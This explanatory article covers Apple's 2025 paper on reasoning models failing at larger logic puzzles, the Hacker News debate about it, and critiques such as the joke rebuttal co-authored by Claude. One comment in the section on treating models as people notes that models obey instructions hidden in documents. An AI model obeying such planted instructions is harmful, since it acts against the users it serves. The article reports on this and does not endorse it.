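# The Hacker News debate over Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" paper, June 2025

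## What did Apple's researchers test, and what did they find?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a paper by Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. They reported that "reasoning" models, then the newest kind of AI language model, solve small logic puzzles well but fail almost completely once the puzzles grow past a certain size. Readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued over whether this meant the models do not reason. They also argued over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was further off than its builders claimed.

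Shojaee and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 7 June 2025, so the June threads were about that version. They revised it on 18 July and again on 20 November, the second time for NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They dropped some puzzle sizes but kept the design and the main findings.

### Reasoning models and standard models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. A standard model answers more or less directly, while a large reasoning model (from here on, a reasoning model) first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it may try an approach, check it, abandon it and start again. The tokens in those steps are called thinking tokens. Companies produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training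 strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

By early 2025 these models were beating standard models on hard math and programming tests, and Apple's researchers wanted to know why. The newer models might have been trained on more material resembling the tests. They might have improved by using far more computation on each answer, which could help any model. Or reinforcement learning might have taught them something that deserves to be called reasoning.

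### Why puzzles and not mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks are poor at distinguishing these explanations because their questions and answers circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. Researchers call this contamination. Shojaee and colleagues still compared the two kinds of model on these benchmarks, giving each the same total number of tokens. A standard model could therefore make several short attempts for each long one by a reasoning model, and the researchers measured how often at least one attempt succeeded. The two kinds performed about equally on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

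That gap may have widened because of a real advantage on harder problems, or because the 2025 questions had less time to leak into training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were if anything easier, but the models did worse on them. Benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right, and an experimenter cannot make a competition problem slightly harder without changing its logic.

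Puzzles are easy to make harder by adding a disk or another pair of travellers. The rules fit in a paragraph, so a model needs no outside knowledge, and a short program can check every move. The researchers also hoped to avoid contamination from training data, but their case for this is weaker. Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses, and they acknowledge in the final version that standard solutions to their puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

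### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, all on the left peg at the start, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the right peg, moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg, and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks the solution takes seven moves:

1. Small disk to the right peg.
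2. Medium disk to the middle peg.
3. Small disk to the middle peg, on top of the medium one.
4. Large disk to the right peg.
5. Small disk to the left peg.
6. Medium disk to the right peg, on top of the large one.
7. Small disk to the right peg, which completes the stack.

The fourth move is the one that moves the largest disk. Before it can happen, all the smaller disks have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to go back on top of the largest. So the shortest solution for N disks consists of the shortest solution for N − 1 disks, one move of the largest disk, and the shortest solution for N − 1 disks again. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, and since M(1) = 1, M(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same.

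| Disks (N) | Fewest moves (2^N − 1) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,095 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

Checker Jumping is played on a single row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backward. With one checker of each colour, the solution takes three moves: red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. With N checkers a side, it takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four a side, so solutions lengthen much more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi.

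River Crossing resembles the old puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people (three in the larger versions) and cannot travel empty. On either bank or in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, because the agents poach each other's clients. Two pairs can cross in five trips and three pairs in eleven.

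In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. It can move only the top block of a stack, either onto another block or onto an empty space. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

### How the test worked

Most of the experiments compared models in two pairs. The first was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. The second was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V3, the standard model on the same base. These comparisons come close to isolating what the extra reasoning steps contribute. The researchers chose these models because outsiders can read their intermediate steps. OpenAI hides these steps in its reasoning models, so its o3-mini appears mainly in the accuracy results. Some tests also include a smaller version of R1. All of these models date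 from early 2025 or slightly before.

Each prompt contained the rules, a small worked example, the starting position and the goal. The researchers asked the models to give the complete list of moves as the final answer, and to write out the complete list for each candidate solution they tried in their thinking. The models had to do this in text, without running any code. The main models could produce at most 64,000 tokens per reply.

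Apple's researchers collected 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and filtered out replies that ignored the requested format. A simulator then played through each list of moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole solution. In Tower of Hanoi, a solution longer than the shortest one still counted if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. All-or-nothing scoring gets harsher as answers lengthen because a small chance of error at each step makes a long error-free sequence unlikely, an effect called error compounding.

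With only 25 samples, a model that succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%, and a model that scores zero might still have a true success rate of around 10%. Chance may well explain small differences between two models on one puzzle, but it cannot plausibly explain a drop from near-perfect to zero.

### Success, then collapse

"The Illusion of Thinking" sorts its results into three levels of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy, and giving them more tokens did not help either. The paper calls this fall, to zero or close to it, "accuracy collapse". The reasoning models collapsed at larger puzzle sizes than the standard models did.

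In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was near-perfect at 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. The best reasoning models still solved more than half of the instances that needed roughly 100 moves. Accuracy dropped sharply from about 8 disks, or 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks, and its accuracy collapsed at 9. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up by outside researchers, reports that the models typically made sound opening moves, then broke rules, returned to earlier positions, or produced sequences that made no sense.

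Claude made mistakes much sooner in River Crossing. It failed the version with three pairs, whose solution has only 11 moves, and its answers typically stayed legal only until about move 4. In Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, the same model often got to around move 100 before its first mistake. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but length alone did not predict failure across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had little to memorise. That would fit the results, but they did not search any training data.

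The first mistake came at inconsistent points, even within one puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, some runs made more than 100 correct moves with 8 disks, while others failed before move 50 with 15 disks. A solver following one fixed method has no obvious reason to make a mistake earlier when there are more disks. On average, the reasoning models got further into a solution than their standard counterparts, but they varied more, and the standard models sometimes lasted longer on the largest puzzles.

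### What happened to the thinking

The researchers were most surprised that the reasoning models reduced their effort, measured in thinking tokens, as puzzles got harder. The models at first used more tokens as puzzles grew, but began to use fewer close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their token limit. This happened with Claude, R1 and o3-mini, at a different puzzle size for each.

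*The Illusion of Thinking* interprets this as a sign of an inherent limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests instead that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish and cut back. Token counts cannot show which interpretation is right.

The researchers also extracted every candidate solution from the models' intermediate steps, mostly Claude's, and checked each one in the simulator. On easy puzzles, the right answer tended to come early, but the model then went on exploring wrong ones, which the field calls overthinking. On medium-difficulty puzzles, wrong attempts came first and the right answer came late. Past the collapse point, none of the candidates were right. In Tower of Hanoi, these three levels were 1 to 3 disks, 4 to 7, and 8 or more.

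Two transcripts in the appendix illustrate this. In one, a model solving Tower of Hanoi with 2 disks finds the correct three-move answer almost immediately, then works through it six more times. Some of this rechecking is understandable, because the description of the goal seems to have been garbled when it reached the model, and the model keeps returning to the discrepancy. In the other, a model working on River Crossing with two pairs rejects legal positions because it overlooks an agent still on the bank. It then submits a plan as correct without noticing that the third trip breaks the rules by leaving an actor with the rival agent. The puzzle takes five trips, so length was not the problem in this case.

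### Handing over the solution

Another experiment helps distinguish failure to find a solution method from failure to carry it out. The researchers put a step-by-step algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the recursive method described above, into the prompt, so the model only had to follow instructions. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The final version of the paper adds the same experiment for Checker Jumping, with similar results.

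The researchers find this striking because devising a solution should take much more work than executing one. They conclude that the models failed at these puzzles because they are weak at following logical steps. For Tower of Hanoi, though, the result is less surprising. In the two-disk transcript the model recites the standard algorithm unprompted, and a model that already knows the method gains little from being told it. The Checker Jumping result is harder to explain this way, since that puzzle is less familiar.

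### What the authors measured and what they concluded

"The Illusion of Thinking" measures how often a model, working only in text, writes out a complete legal sequence of moves in a single reply, and how many tokens it uses in the process. The tested models' success rate drops steeply as the puzzles get harder.

The title and conclusion go well beyond these measurements. "The Illusion of Thinking" says that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The abstract on Apple's website ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", where the June preprint has only "questions about their reasoning capabilities". The larger claim follows from the measurements only if failing to produce long exact sequences in four puzzles amounts to failing at reasoning in general. The experiments do not test that assumption, and the paper's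 limitations section concedes that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The middle regime also fits poorly with the title, since the intermediate steps there produced correct answers that the standard models could not match.

Public discussion of the paper left out most of these qualifications. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quoted Ruben Hassid, who runs a tool for writing LinkedIn posts, as saying that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". The software engineer Sean Goedecke, who disliked the paper even though he doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, noted in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025) that people widely understood it this way.

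## What did Hacker News readers argue about?

The main Hacker News thread about the paper was under way by 7 June 2025 and drew about 270 comments. The stored copy is early and partial, so it shows which arguments people made but not how many readers held them. Smaller threads followed about essays responding to the paper. Their scores were stored in February 2026 by frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News. A score mostly reflects how many readers voted for a link, so it is weak evidence of who won the argument in the comments.

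### AGI and the missing breakthrough

One of the longer exchanges began with a joke by actinium226, who recalled everyone saying that AGI was just around the corner and remarked on how well the "Gartner hype cycle" captured this. The cycle is a curve, popularised by the research firm Gartner, that shows a new technology attracting inflated expectations and then disappointment. This is a weak argument, because technologies that eventually deliver are supposed to follow the same curve. Elsewhere in the thread, Jensson made a better argument that AGI within a few years is very unlikely if it depends on a breakthrough nobody has made yet, because such breakthroughs are very rare.

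roenxi thought the outlook for AGI was as good as before, or better. On this view, papers like Apple's show engineers where to work, and the remaining problems are few and easier than the ones already solved. roenxi called the next wall "more of a low fence". But finding where a model fails is a long way from knowing how to fix it, and the obvious fix for Tower of Hanoi, giving the model the algorithm, had not worked.

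drodgers agreed with the sceptics that the models reasoned poorly, and was frightened anyway. Models had become only a little less dim-witted in the last few years, drodgers wrote, yet far more useful, thanks to better knowledge, context and tools. A system that already knew almost everything might therefore be one or two breakthroughs away from out-planning people, very fast and on every subject at once. The leading labs were all looking for those breakthroughs because better reasoning is so useful. drodgers did allow that the problem might be really hard, or might need 100,000 times more computing power.

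Jensson and drodgers disagree less than they seem to. Both think the models lack something important and that somebody has to discover how to provide it. They differ on how soon that is likely to happen, and nobody can work that out from the models' accuracy on four puzzles.

antics had a good explanation of why neither camp would move. As antics read them, Apple's researchers believe that the models are "omniscient, but also dim-witted", and want to know whether this will last. Optimists will keep thinking that the models are getting less dim-witted, while sceptics will put every improvement down to more knowledge. Changing minds would take an experiment that separates the two much more cleanly. antics still thought the question mattered, because all-knowing but dim models would end up as superb assistants and another line of business software, with no wider transformation of the economy.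 drodgers doubted even that, since enough knowledge, speed and trial and error might let dim models replace people anyway.

In a smaller thread, which had 81 points, readers argued about whether the limit on puzzle size was fixed. The thread was about "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?", Gary Marcus's essay on the Apple paper, which Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, had republished. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs). golol read Apple's accuracy chart as showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet collapsed at a puzzle size of about 3 without thinking and about 7 with it. golol argued that the extra steps, whatever one calls them, raised the limit measurably, and that bigger models with better training would raise it further. threeseed replied that there was no evidence for this, and that new models might become cheaper and faster without becoming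 much better. golol pointed to the improvement between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3.

golol's gain is larger than it looks. In Tower of Hanoi, going from 3 disks to 7 means going from 7 moves to 127. But golol also guessed that people have a limit of their own, at "12 or 20 or whatever", and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. At one move a second, that is twelve days without sleep.

### What counts as reasoning

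nialv7 complained that the paper asks whether models are capable of "generalizable reasoning" or only of pattern matching, without properly defining either. nialv7 wanted definitions first, and then a demonstration that humans can do whatever the definition requires. crvdgc supplied one: in this paper, generalizable reasoning means finding a method that solves the puzzle, and so being able to carry it out on puzzles of any size.

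This definition is usable, but it combines two abilities that didn't always occur together in the experiment. In Tower of Hanoi, a model could recite the method and still fail to carry it out. Someone who thinks reasoning is mostly about finding the method will count that as successful reasoning followed by a clerical failure. The "any size" requirement is also too strict for anyone to meet, because thirty disks take more than a billion moves, or 34 years at one per second. The definition needs some allowance for limited time and paper, and people could easily disagree about how much.

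imiric objected to the vocabulary altogether. Reasoning models generate text and then use it as context for their answer, imiric wrote, and calling this thinking only feeds the hype. antics replied that anyone who rejects the researchers' notion of reasoning should give another and explain why it is better. Kon5ole brought up the old comparison with submarines, which can't swim but still get through the water. Jensson took the comparison literally. A submarine may be faster than a fish, but it can't manoeuvre like one, and there are likewise many things for which we still need human intelligence. That is a more useful way to have the argument, because it replaces a dispute about a verb with a list of tasks that somebody could check.

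The largest of the smaller threads, with 343 points, discussed a second Marcus essay, "Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper and why they fall short". travisjungroth posted a puzzle made of invented words, so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. In the puzzle, Kwomps can zark but can't plimf, Ghirns are much like Kwomps, Plyzers have the skills that Ghirns lack, and quoning is a type of plimfing. The model had to work out who should plimf an object and how. It correctly answered that Plyzers should do it by quoning. firesteelrain said that this was just a truth table, a grid that lists which combinations of statements hold. travisjungroth asked whether reasoning no longer counted if someone could write it as a truth table.

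travisjungroth had the better of that exchange, though the example shows only that a model can handle a few deductions in unfamiliar words. Apple's results on small puzzles are compatible with that. The disagreement is over longer chains.

Other readers cited their own tests, which had mixed results. labrador reported that three advanced models had "choked" when asked to estimate how many pianos lie at the bottom of the sea. Several readers tried the question and got sensible estimates on the first try, and FINDarkside noted that one of labrador's three models, GPT-4o, wasn't a reasoning model. yen223 suspected that people disagreed about what language models can do because they were using such different ones.

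### Whether people would do better

thomasahle compared Apple's finding to the observation that language models can't multiply 20-digit numbers. Most people can't either, and thomasahle had tried it with pen and paper and kept making mistakes. Jensson replied that people designed missiles and jet aircraft before they had computers. They did it by taking more time, inventing better methods and using more paper. Brains did not evolve for such calculations, but a general intelligence finds a way to do them with what it has.

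thomasahle then bet that 95% of people would fail to multiply two 10-digit numbers correctly, even for $100. The school method needs 100 single-digit multiplications for that, and 400 for two 20-digit numbers, before any adding up. Someone who slips once in 200 steps would get through the first 61% of the time and the second 13% of the time. The bet therefore looks pessimistic, especially as people can check their work, but thomasahle's own failures at 20 digits are what one would expect. thomasahle also suggested repeating some of the "LLMs can't think" studies on human subjects. Apple's researchers had not done this, so both sides were guessing about people.

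Goedecke made a similar argument about Tower of Hanoi in his critique. Many people could not work out a thousand moves correctly by hand, he wrote, and they lack patience and conscientiousness rather than the ability to reason. In the thread on his post, which had 57 points, codeflo answered that the puzzle needs hardly any reasoning. For an even number of disks, starting on peg A and finishing on peg C, it is enough to repeat three steps:

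1. Make the one legal move between pegs A and B.
2. Make the one legal move between pegs A and C.
3. Make the one legal move between pegs B and C.

codeflo thought a motivated second-grader could follow this. vidarh dared codeflo to get one to do so without an error for a large number of disks. vidarh also objected that Apple had run the models at a "temperature" of 1, a setting at which a model picks each token partly at random and sometimes passes over the one it rates most likely. A fair human version, vidarh wrote, would now and then force the child to make a move other than the one they were surest of.

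munksbeer objected that the solver must also keep track of where every disk is, and challenged a defender of codeflo's position to work out the 1,300th move in their head. There is in fact a shortcut. In the shortest solution, the disk that moves depends only on how many times the move's number can be halved evenly. Since 1,300 is 2 × 2 × 325, the third-smallest disk moves, and a little more arithmetic gives the pegs. This is the kind of thing Jensson had in mind: a person who gets tired of counting may look for a better method.

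mannykannot put the case against the models most clearly. People who see the general solution to Tower of Hanoi do enormously better than people who don't, and the models performed like the second group. If they had done well, one could have dismissed the puzzle as too easy to show much. It is harder to dismiss it when they do badly.

In the "Seven replies" thread, ummonk expected a smart human asked to write out thousands of moves to say "that's too much" rather than give a faulty answer. thomasahle, citing someone who had examined model outputs, replied that the models had done that, explaining the method instead of listing every move, and had got no credit. emp17344 doubted that the source was reliable.

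The comparison with impatient humans works best for very long answers, such as Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. It is a much weaker explanation for Claude's failure at River Crossing, since few people would call 11 moves too long to write down.

### Whether the models should have had tools

thomasahle also pointed out that any of the models could have solved all four puzzles perfectly if Apple's researchers had let them write code. A model would write a short program, a computer would run it, and the program would print the moves. Nobody would seriously solve a 15-disk puzzle any other way.

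Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection in the final version of their paper, in November 2025. They explained that they had banned tools because they wanted to test reasoning, just as some exams don't allow software. That is a fair reason, but the ban also limits what the results can show, because a student who fails an exam without software may do good work with it.

Three scientists at the drug company Pfizer argued that a model without tools is the wrong thing to test. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) praise the study's rigour and accept that performance drops sharply, but they attribute the drop to the experiment rather than to a built-in limit on reasoning. They call it an "agentic gap", the difference between what a model can do by writing text and what it can do as an agent that acts through tools.

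Hacker News readers disagreed again in the "Seven replies" thread about whether it matters what a model can do without tools. charcircuit wrote that a model with tools "can solve anything", so it is interesting to measure what it can do without them. barrkel didn't think tools let a model solve anything, and thought its abilities without them were beside the point. barrkel argued that AI is exciting because it might automate work, and people at work have computers. charcircuit replied that Apple's researchers weren't trying to find out what models can automate.

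The ban on tools makes sense as a way to test whether a long chain of written steps amounts to dependable reasoning. But Khan and colleagues and barrkel are right that the ban removes much of what matters if the question is what an AI system can do for an employer.

RugnirViking made the most useful objection to the pro-tools side. A model asked to write a Tower of Hanoi program can draw on many existing ones. On a new problem, it has to work through the steps in order, stay on task, notice its mistakes and go back, and a code interpreter does none of this. So solving these four puzzles with code would have been weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar work. A better test would give a model tools and a problem whose solution isn't in any textbook.

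### Whether the puzzles were a good choice

Goedecke thought Tower of Hanoi was a worse test of reasoning than the mathematics and coding benchmarks it was meant to improve on. He objected that Apple's researchers distrusted those benchmarks because of contamination, but then chose well-known puzzles with the same problem. He also noted that companies train reasoning models on mathematics and code rather than on puzzles. Both points can be true, because a model can learn the standard solution from web text without any practice in carrying it out.

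His second point can support either side. It may mean that Apple tested the models on something they had never practised, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they do the work they are built for. But the paper was about whether reasoning generalises, and there is reason to doubt that it does if practice on hard mathematics doesn't carry over to a game whose rules fit in a paragraph.

In the "Seven replies" thread, bowsamic complained that the researchers had no way of choosing puzzles from outside the training data. roywiggins, a sceptic, replied by asking whether it wasn't worse for a model to have trained on Tower of Hanoi and still fail. It is worse for the model's reliability, but training on the puzzles also makes the successes harder to interpret, since a model may solve small puzzles from memory.

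Workaccount2 thought this meant no result could count in the models' favour, because people put right answers down to memorisation and wrong ones down to an inability to reason. Jensson replied that both can be true, because a model may remember a great deal imprecisely and be unable to fill the gaps by reasoning. This explanation is coherent, but it fits almost any mixture of right and wrong answers, so it needs independent evidence of what the model has memorised.

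no_op made this point about the paper itself, in the thread on "A Knockout Blow". The drop in accuracy was a finding, no_op wrote, while the explanation, that models match patterns they have seen more or less often in training, was speculation. no_op suggested three ways to test it:

- Search the training data to see whether models do worse on puzzles that are rarer there.
- Give models the rules of new games that appear nowhere in it.
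- Use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to see what happens as it solves a puzzle.

Apple's researchers had done none of these, and no_op thought people were treating a guess as a fact. somethingsome doubted that new games would settle much. A model may match a new puzzle to old data through similarities that no human would recognise, so success wouldn't rule out pattern matching. If so, "pattern matching" is compatible with every result, and it is unclear what it would mean for models to do it *instead of* reasoning. Searching the training data would be more informative, at least for River Crossing, where the researchers' own explanation depends on examples being rare.

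### Apple's motives

By mid-2025 Apple was well behind its rivals in AI, and some readers thought this explained the paper. davedx, an Apple shareholder, quoted a Reddit user's claim that Apple was "circling the wagons" because it had no AI technology of its own worth mentioning. davedx asked why Apple's employees were spending their time "casting shade" on other companies' models instead of catching up.

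emp17344 replied that the researchers were highly accomplished and had no stake in Apple's success, and that dismissing their peer-reviewed work as sour grapes was dishonest. Parts of this were wrong. android521 pointed out that people whom Apple pays do have a stake in it, and reliabilityguy asked how emp17344 knew that anyone had reviewed the paper. In June it was still a preprint.

JimDabell had a better reply to davedx, arguing that getting a few researchers to publish a critical paper would be a feeble way for Apple to make its competitors look bad. tikhonj saw no need to assume a hidden motive, since researchers study AI to understand it.

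Motives are a reason to check a result carefully, and outsiders could check this one. The puzzles are public, most of the models were available to anyone, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* later reported its own tests. As dandellion remarked, showing that the authors' data or procedure is flawed takes much more effort than arguing about their incentives.

### Treating models as people

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, also wrote an essay about the paper. The thread on his essay had 56 points and was largely about whether to think of language models as people. withinboredom had met users who believed that ChatGPT was still thinking about their last conversation while they were away. Output such as "give me five minutes" encourages this belief. tough described asking about a parenting problem and getting a "personal anecdote" about a parent ChatGPT supposedly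 knew.

TeMPOraL nevertheless argued that thinking of models as "quasi-humans" is the least wrong approach available to most users. People who refuse to do so, TeMPOraL said, are constantly surprised when a model invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document, while anyone who imagines a gullible person in its place would expect both. In this view, users only need to ask what a human would do in the same situation, without assuming that the model has feelings or intentions.

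tsimionescu replied that this gives people the wrong idea about trust. We trust people who haven't lied to us so far, but a hundred correct answers from a model tell you nothing about whether the next will be correct. Taken literally, that is too strong. If the questions are all of one kind, a hundred right answers in a row suggest an error rate below about 3%. The trouble comes when the next question is harder in a way the user doesn't notice. A user who had watched Claude solve Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks again and again would have had little warning of what happened at 8.

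## Were the failures caused by the test itself?

The best-known case against Apple's test began as a joke. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply dated 10 June 2025, three days after the preprint. He blamed the results on the experiment, arguing that the models had run out of tokens, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the scoring treated a model that declined to write out every move like one that couldn't solve the puzzle. Lawsen had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, write much of the reply and listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as the first author.

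### How the joke spread

Many readers missed the clue. 9to5Mac called it a "detailed rebuttal" in *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025), and VentureBeat presented it as new evidence that the test setup had caused the collapse. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, at first attributed it to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back*. That story also misstated one objection, saying that six people could not cross the river, when the impossible version of the puzzle has six *pairs*.

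Lawsen admitted in a Substack essay, "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral", that his paper was a joke. The Decoder reported him saying that it was full of errors and that he found its success "kind of scary". He had expected readers to realise it was a joke when they saw the first author's name. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quoted the part of the essay in which a researcher tells Lawsen that real conference submissions are often about this good. Lawsen wrote that this was when he realised he had "messed up".

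Even after the correction, Marcus complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that people were still sharing the joke paper as a real refutation. In November 2025, Hongsup Shin still attributed it to Anthropic researchers in a write-up of a discussion at the Austin ML Journal Club. Shin added a correction six days later, after hearing from someone at the company.

Lawsen posted a corrected version on 16 June. Other people made the same objections in earnest, and Shojaee and colleagues answered the main ones in an appendix to their November revision.

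### Token limits

With enough disks, a Tower of Hanoi solution no longer fits in one reply. VentureBeat quoted an X user, @scaling01, who argued that every model must score zero above 13 disks for this reason alone.

Lawsen's first version put the largest puzzle that would fit within the token limit at 7 or 8 disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves, as 5 × (2^N − 1)². Apple's prompt asked for complete lists, but not for a new one after every move. By Lawsen's formula, 8 disks would take about 325,000 tokens, five times the 64,000-token limit, but DeepSeek-R1 solved some of its 8-disk puzzles. The formula also doesn't give the stated figure of 7 or 8 disks, since 64,000 tokens would allow only 6.

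In the corrected version Lawsen dropped the square and allowed 10 tokens per move, which gives very different numbers:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The token limit makes 13 disks impossible for the main models, but it can't explain a collapse at 8 or 9 disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the available tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

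Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 disks from the final version of their paper. They should probably have removed 12 as well, because thinking tokens count towards the limit. A model that wrote the 12-disk list of moves once in its thinking and again in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. The 9-disk list would have fit twelve times.

Lawsen's fallback argument was that the models stopped early even though they could have continued. The evidence was a screenshot from @scaling01, in which a model breaks off a Tower of Hanoi solution to avoid making it too long. Maria Sukhareva, an AI specialist at Siemens, objected in *On Illusion of Thinking* that this was a single post. She added that even @scaling01 did not expect early stopping to account for the whole drop.

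The better answer from Apple's researchers was that the models made wrong moves long before they would have run out of space. With 8 disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with 10 disks around move 100 out of 1,023. A model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, so stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move a fifth of the way through. Early stopping could still explain some of the failures, and perhaps part of the fall in thinking tokens, but someone would have to count how often it happened.

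Asking for only a few moves at a time tests the token-limit explanation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Spanish researchers, did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Each request gave the model the current position and asked for the next few moves, so no single reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, much as the models Apple tested had. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at 4 disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing.

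This is good evidence against the token limit as the cause, though it leaves other explanations open. The model still has to get all 255 moves right across the short requests, so small errors can add up as they do in one long reply. Splitting the task may also make it harder. @scaling01 had found that models did worse when it was split, and blamed the loss of the earlier moves and of any overall plan.

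### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In the June version, Apple's researchers gave the models puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and no sequence of trips gets everyone across. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, at most three pairs can cross with a two-seat boat and at most five with a three-seat boat, while any number can cross with four seats.

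The models' zero scores on the impossible puzzles are not evidence of their reasoning ability. Lawsen's "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" goes further, saying that the models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it gives no example of a model doing so.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes from the final version. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, where the boat needs four seats, but never say outright that they had set impossible puzzles. They fairly point out in their defence that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs. Sukhareva (2025) had said the same in June, in *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'*. Deleting the impossible sizes removes the right-hand end of Apple's chart but doesn't change where accuracy drops.

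The Spanish retest, which used only solvable puzzles, is harder to reconcile with Apple's conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty when the boat had two or four seats, and with four it got as many as 100 pairs across. With three seats, it struggled with four pairs and even more with five. Two-seat puzzles are solvable only with two or three pairs, so its success there seems to include the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed.

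The two studies used different models, so both results may be right. But if a reasoning model from the same year could solve the three-pair puzzle, Claude's failure on it is stronger evidence of a weakness in Claude than of a limit that all such models share.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-seat boat leaves nothing to plan. One pair can take a second pair across, come back together, fetch a third pair, and repeat until everyone is over, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Apple's researchers have a point that the four-seat version is a poor test of planning. Still, 100 pairs take 197 trips this way, and the model wrote them out reliably. That is not far short of the 255 moves for 8 disks, where the same model failed, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

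### Small errors that add up

Occasional mistakes can explain a steep drop in accuracy, even without a token limit. If a model has the same chance p of getting each move right, and mistakes are independent, it gets all T moves right with probability p^T, which falls exponentially as T grows.

A rough calculation, which neither Apple's researchers nor Lawsen made, shows what DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate at 8 disks would imply. If p^255 = 0.182, then p is about 0.9933, or one mistake in every 150 moves. Keeping p fixed gives the following predictions for other sizes:

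| Disks | Moves | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (used to set p) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

If a model has a fixed chance of error on each move, each extra disk roughly squares its success rate, because the number of moves doubles. This barely changes a rate near 100% but cuts 40% to 16%, so a chart of success rate against number of disks appears to show a collapse. With a true success rate of 3%, a batch of 25 attempts would contain no successes nearly half the time. R1's reported collapse at 9 disks is therefore what one would expect from a model that is no worse at each move than it was at 8.

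Lawsen's paper mentions this kind of argument but rejects it, arguing that models can notice their limits and adapt. Sukhareva objected that once a solver has found the pattern, the later moves follow from it, so each one is not a separate chance of error. That is true of working out the moves, but a solver can still make mistakes while writing them down, as people do in long multiplication by hand.

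In reply, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, so it always picked the most likely token. Its accuracy still collapsed on every puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi it did slightly worse, failing at 8 disks, where it had scored 18.2% at the ordinary setting. They concluded that sampling was not the main cause of the failures.

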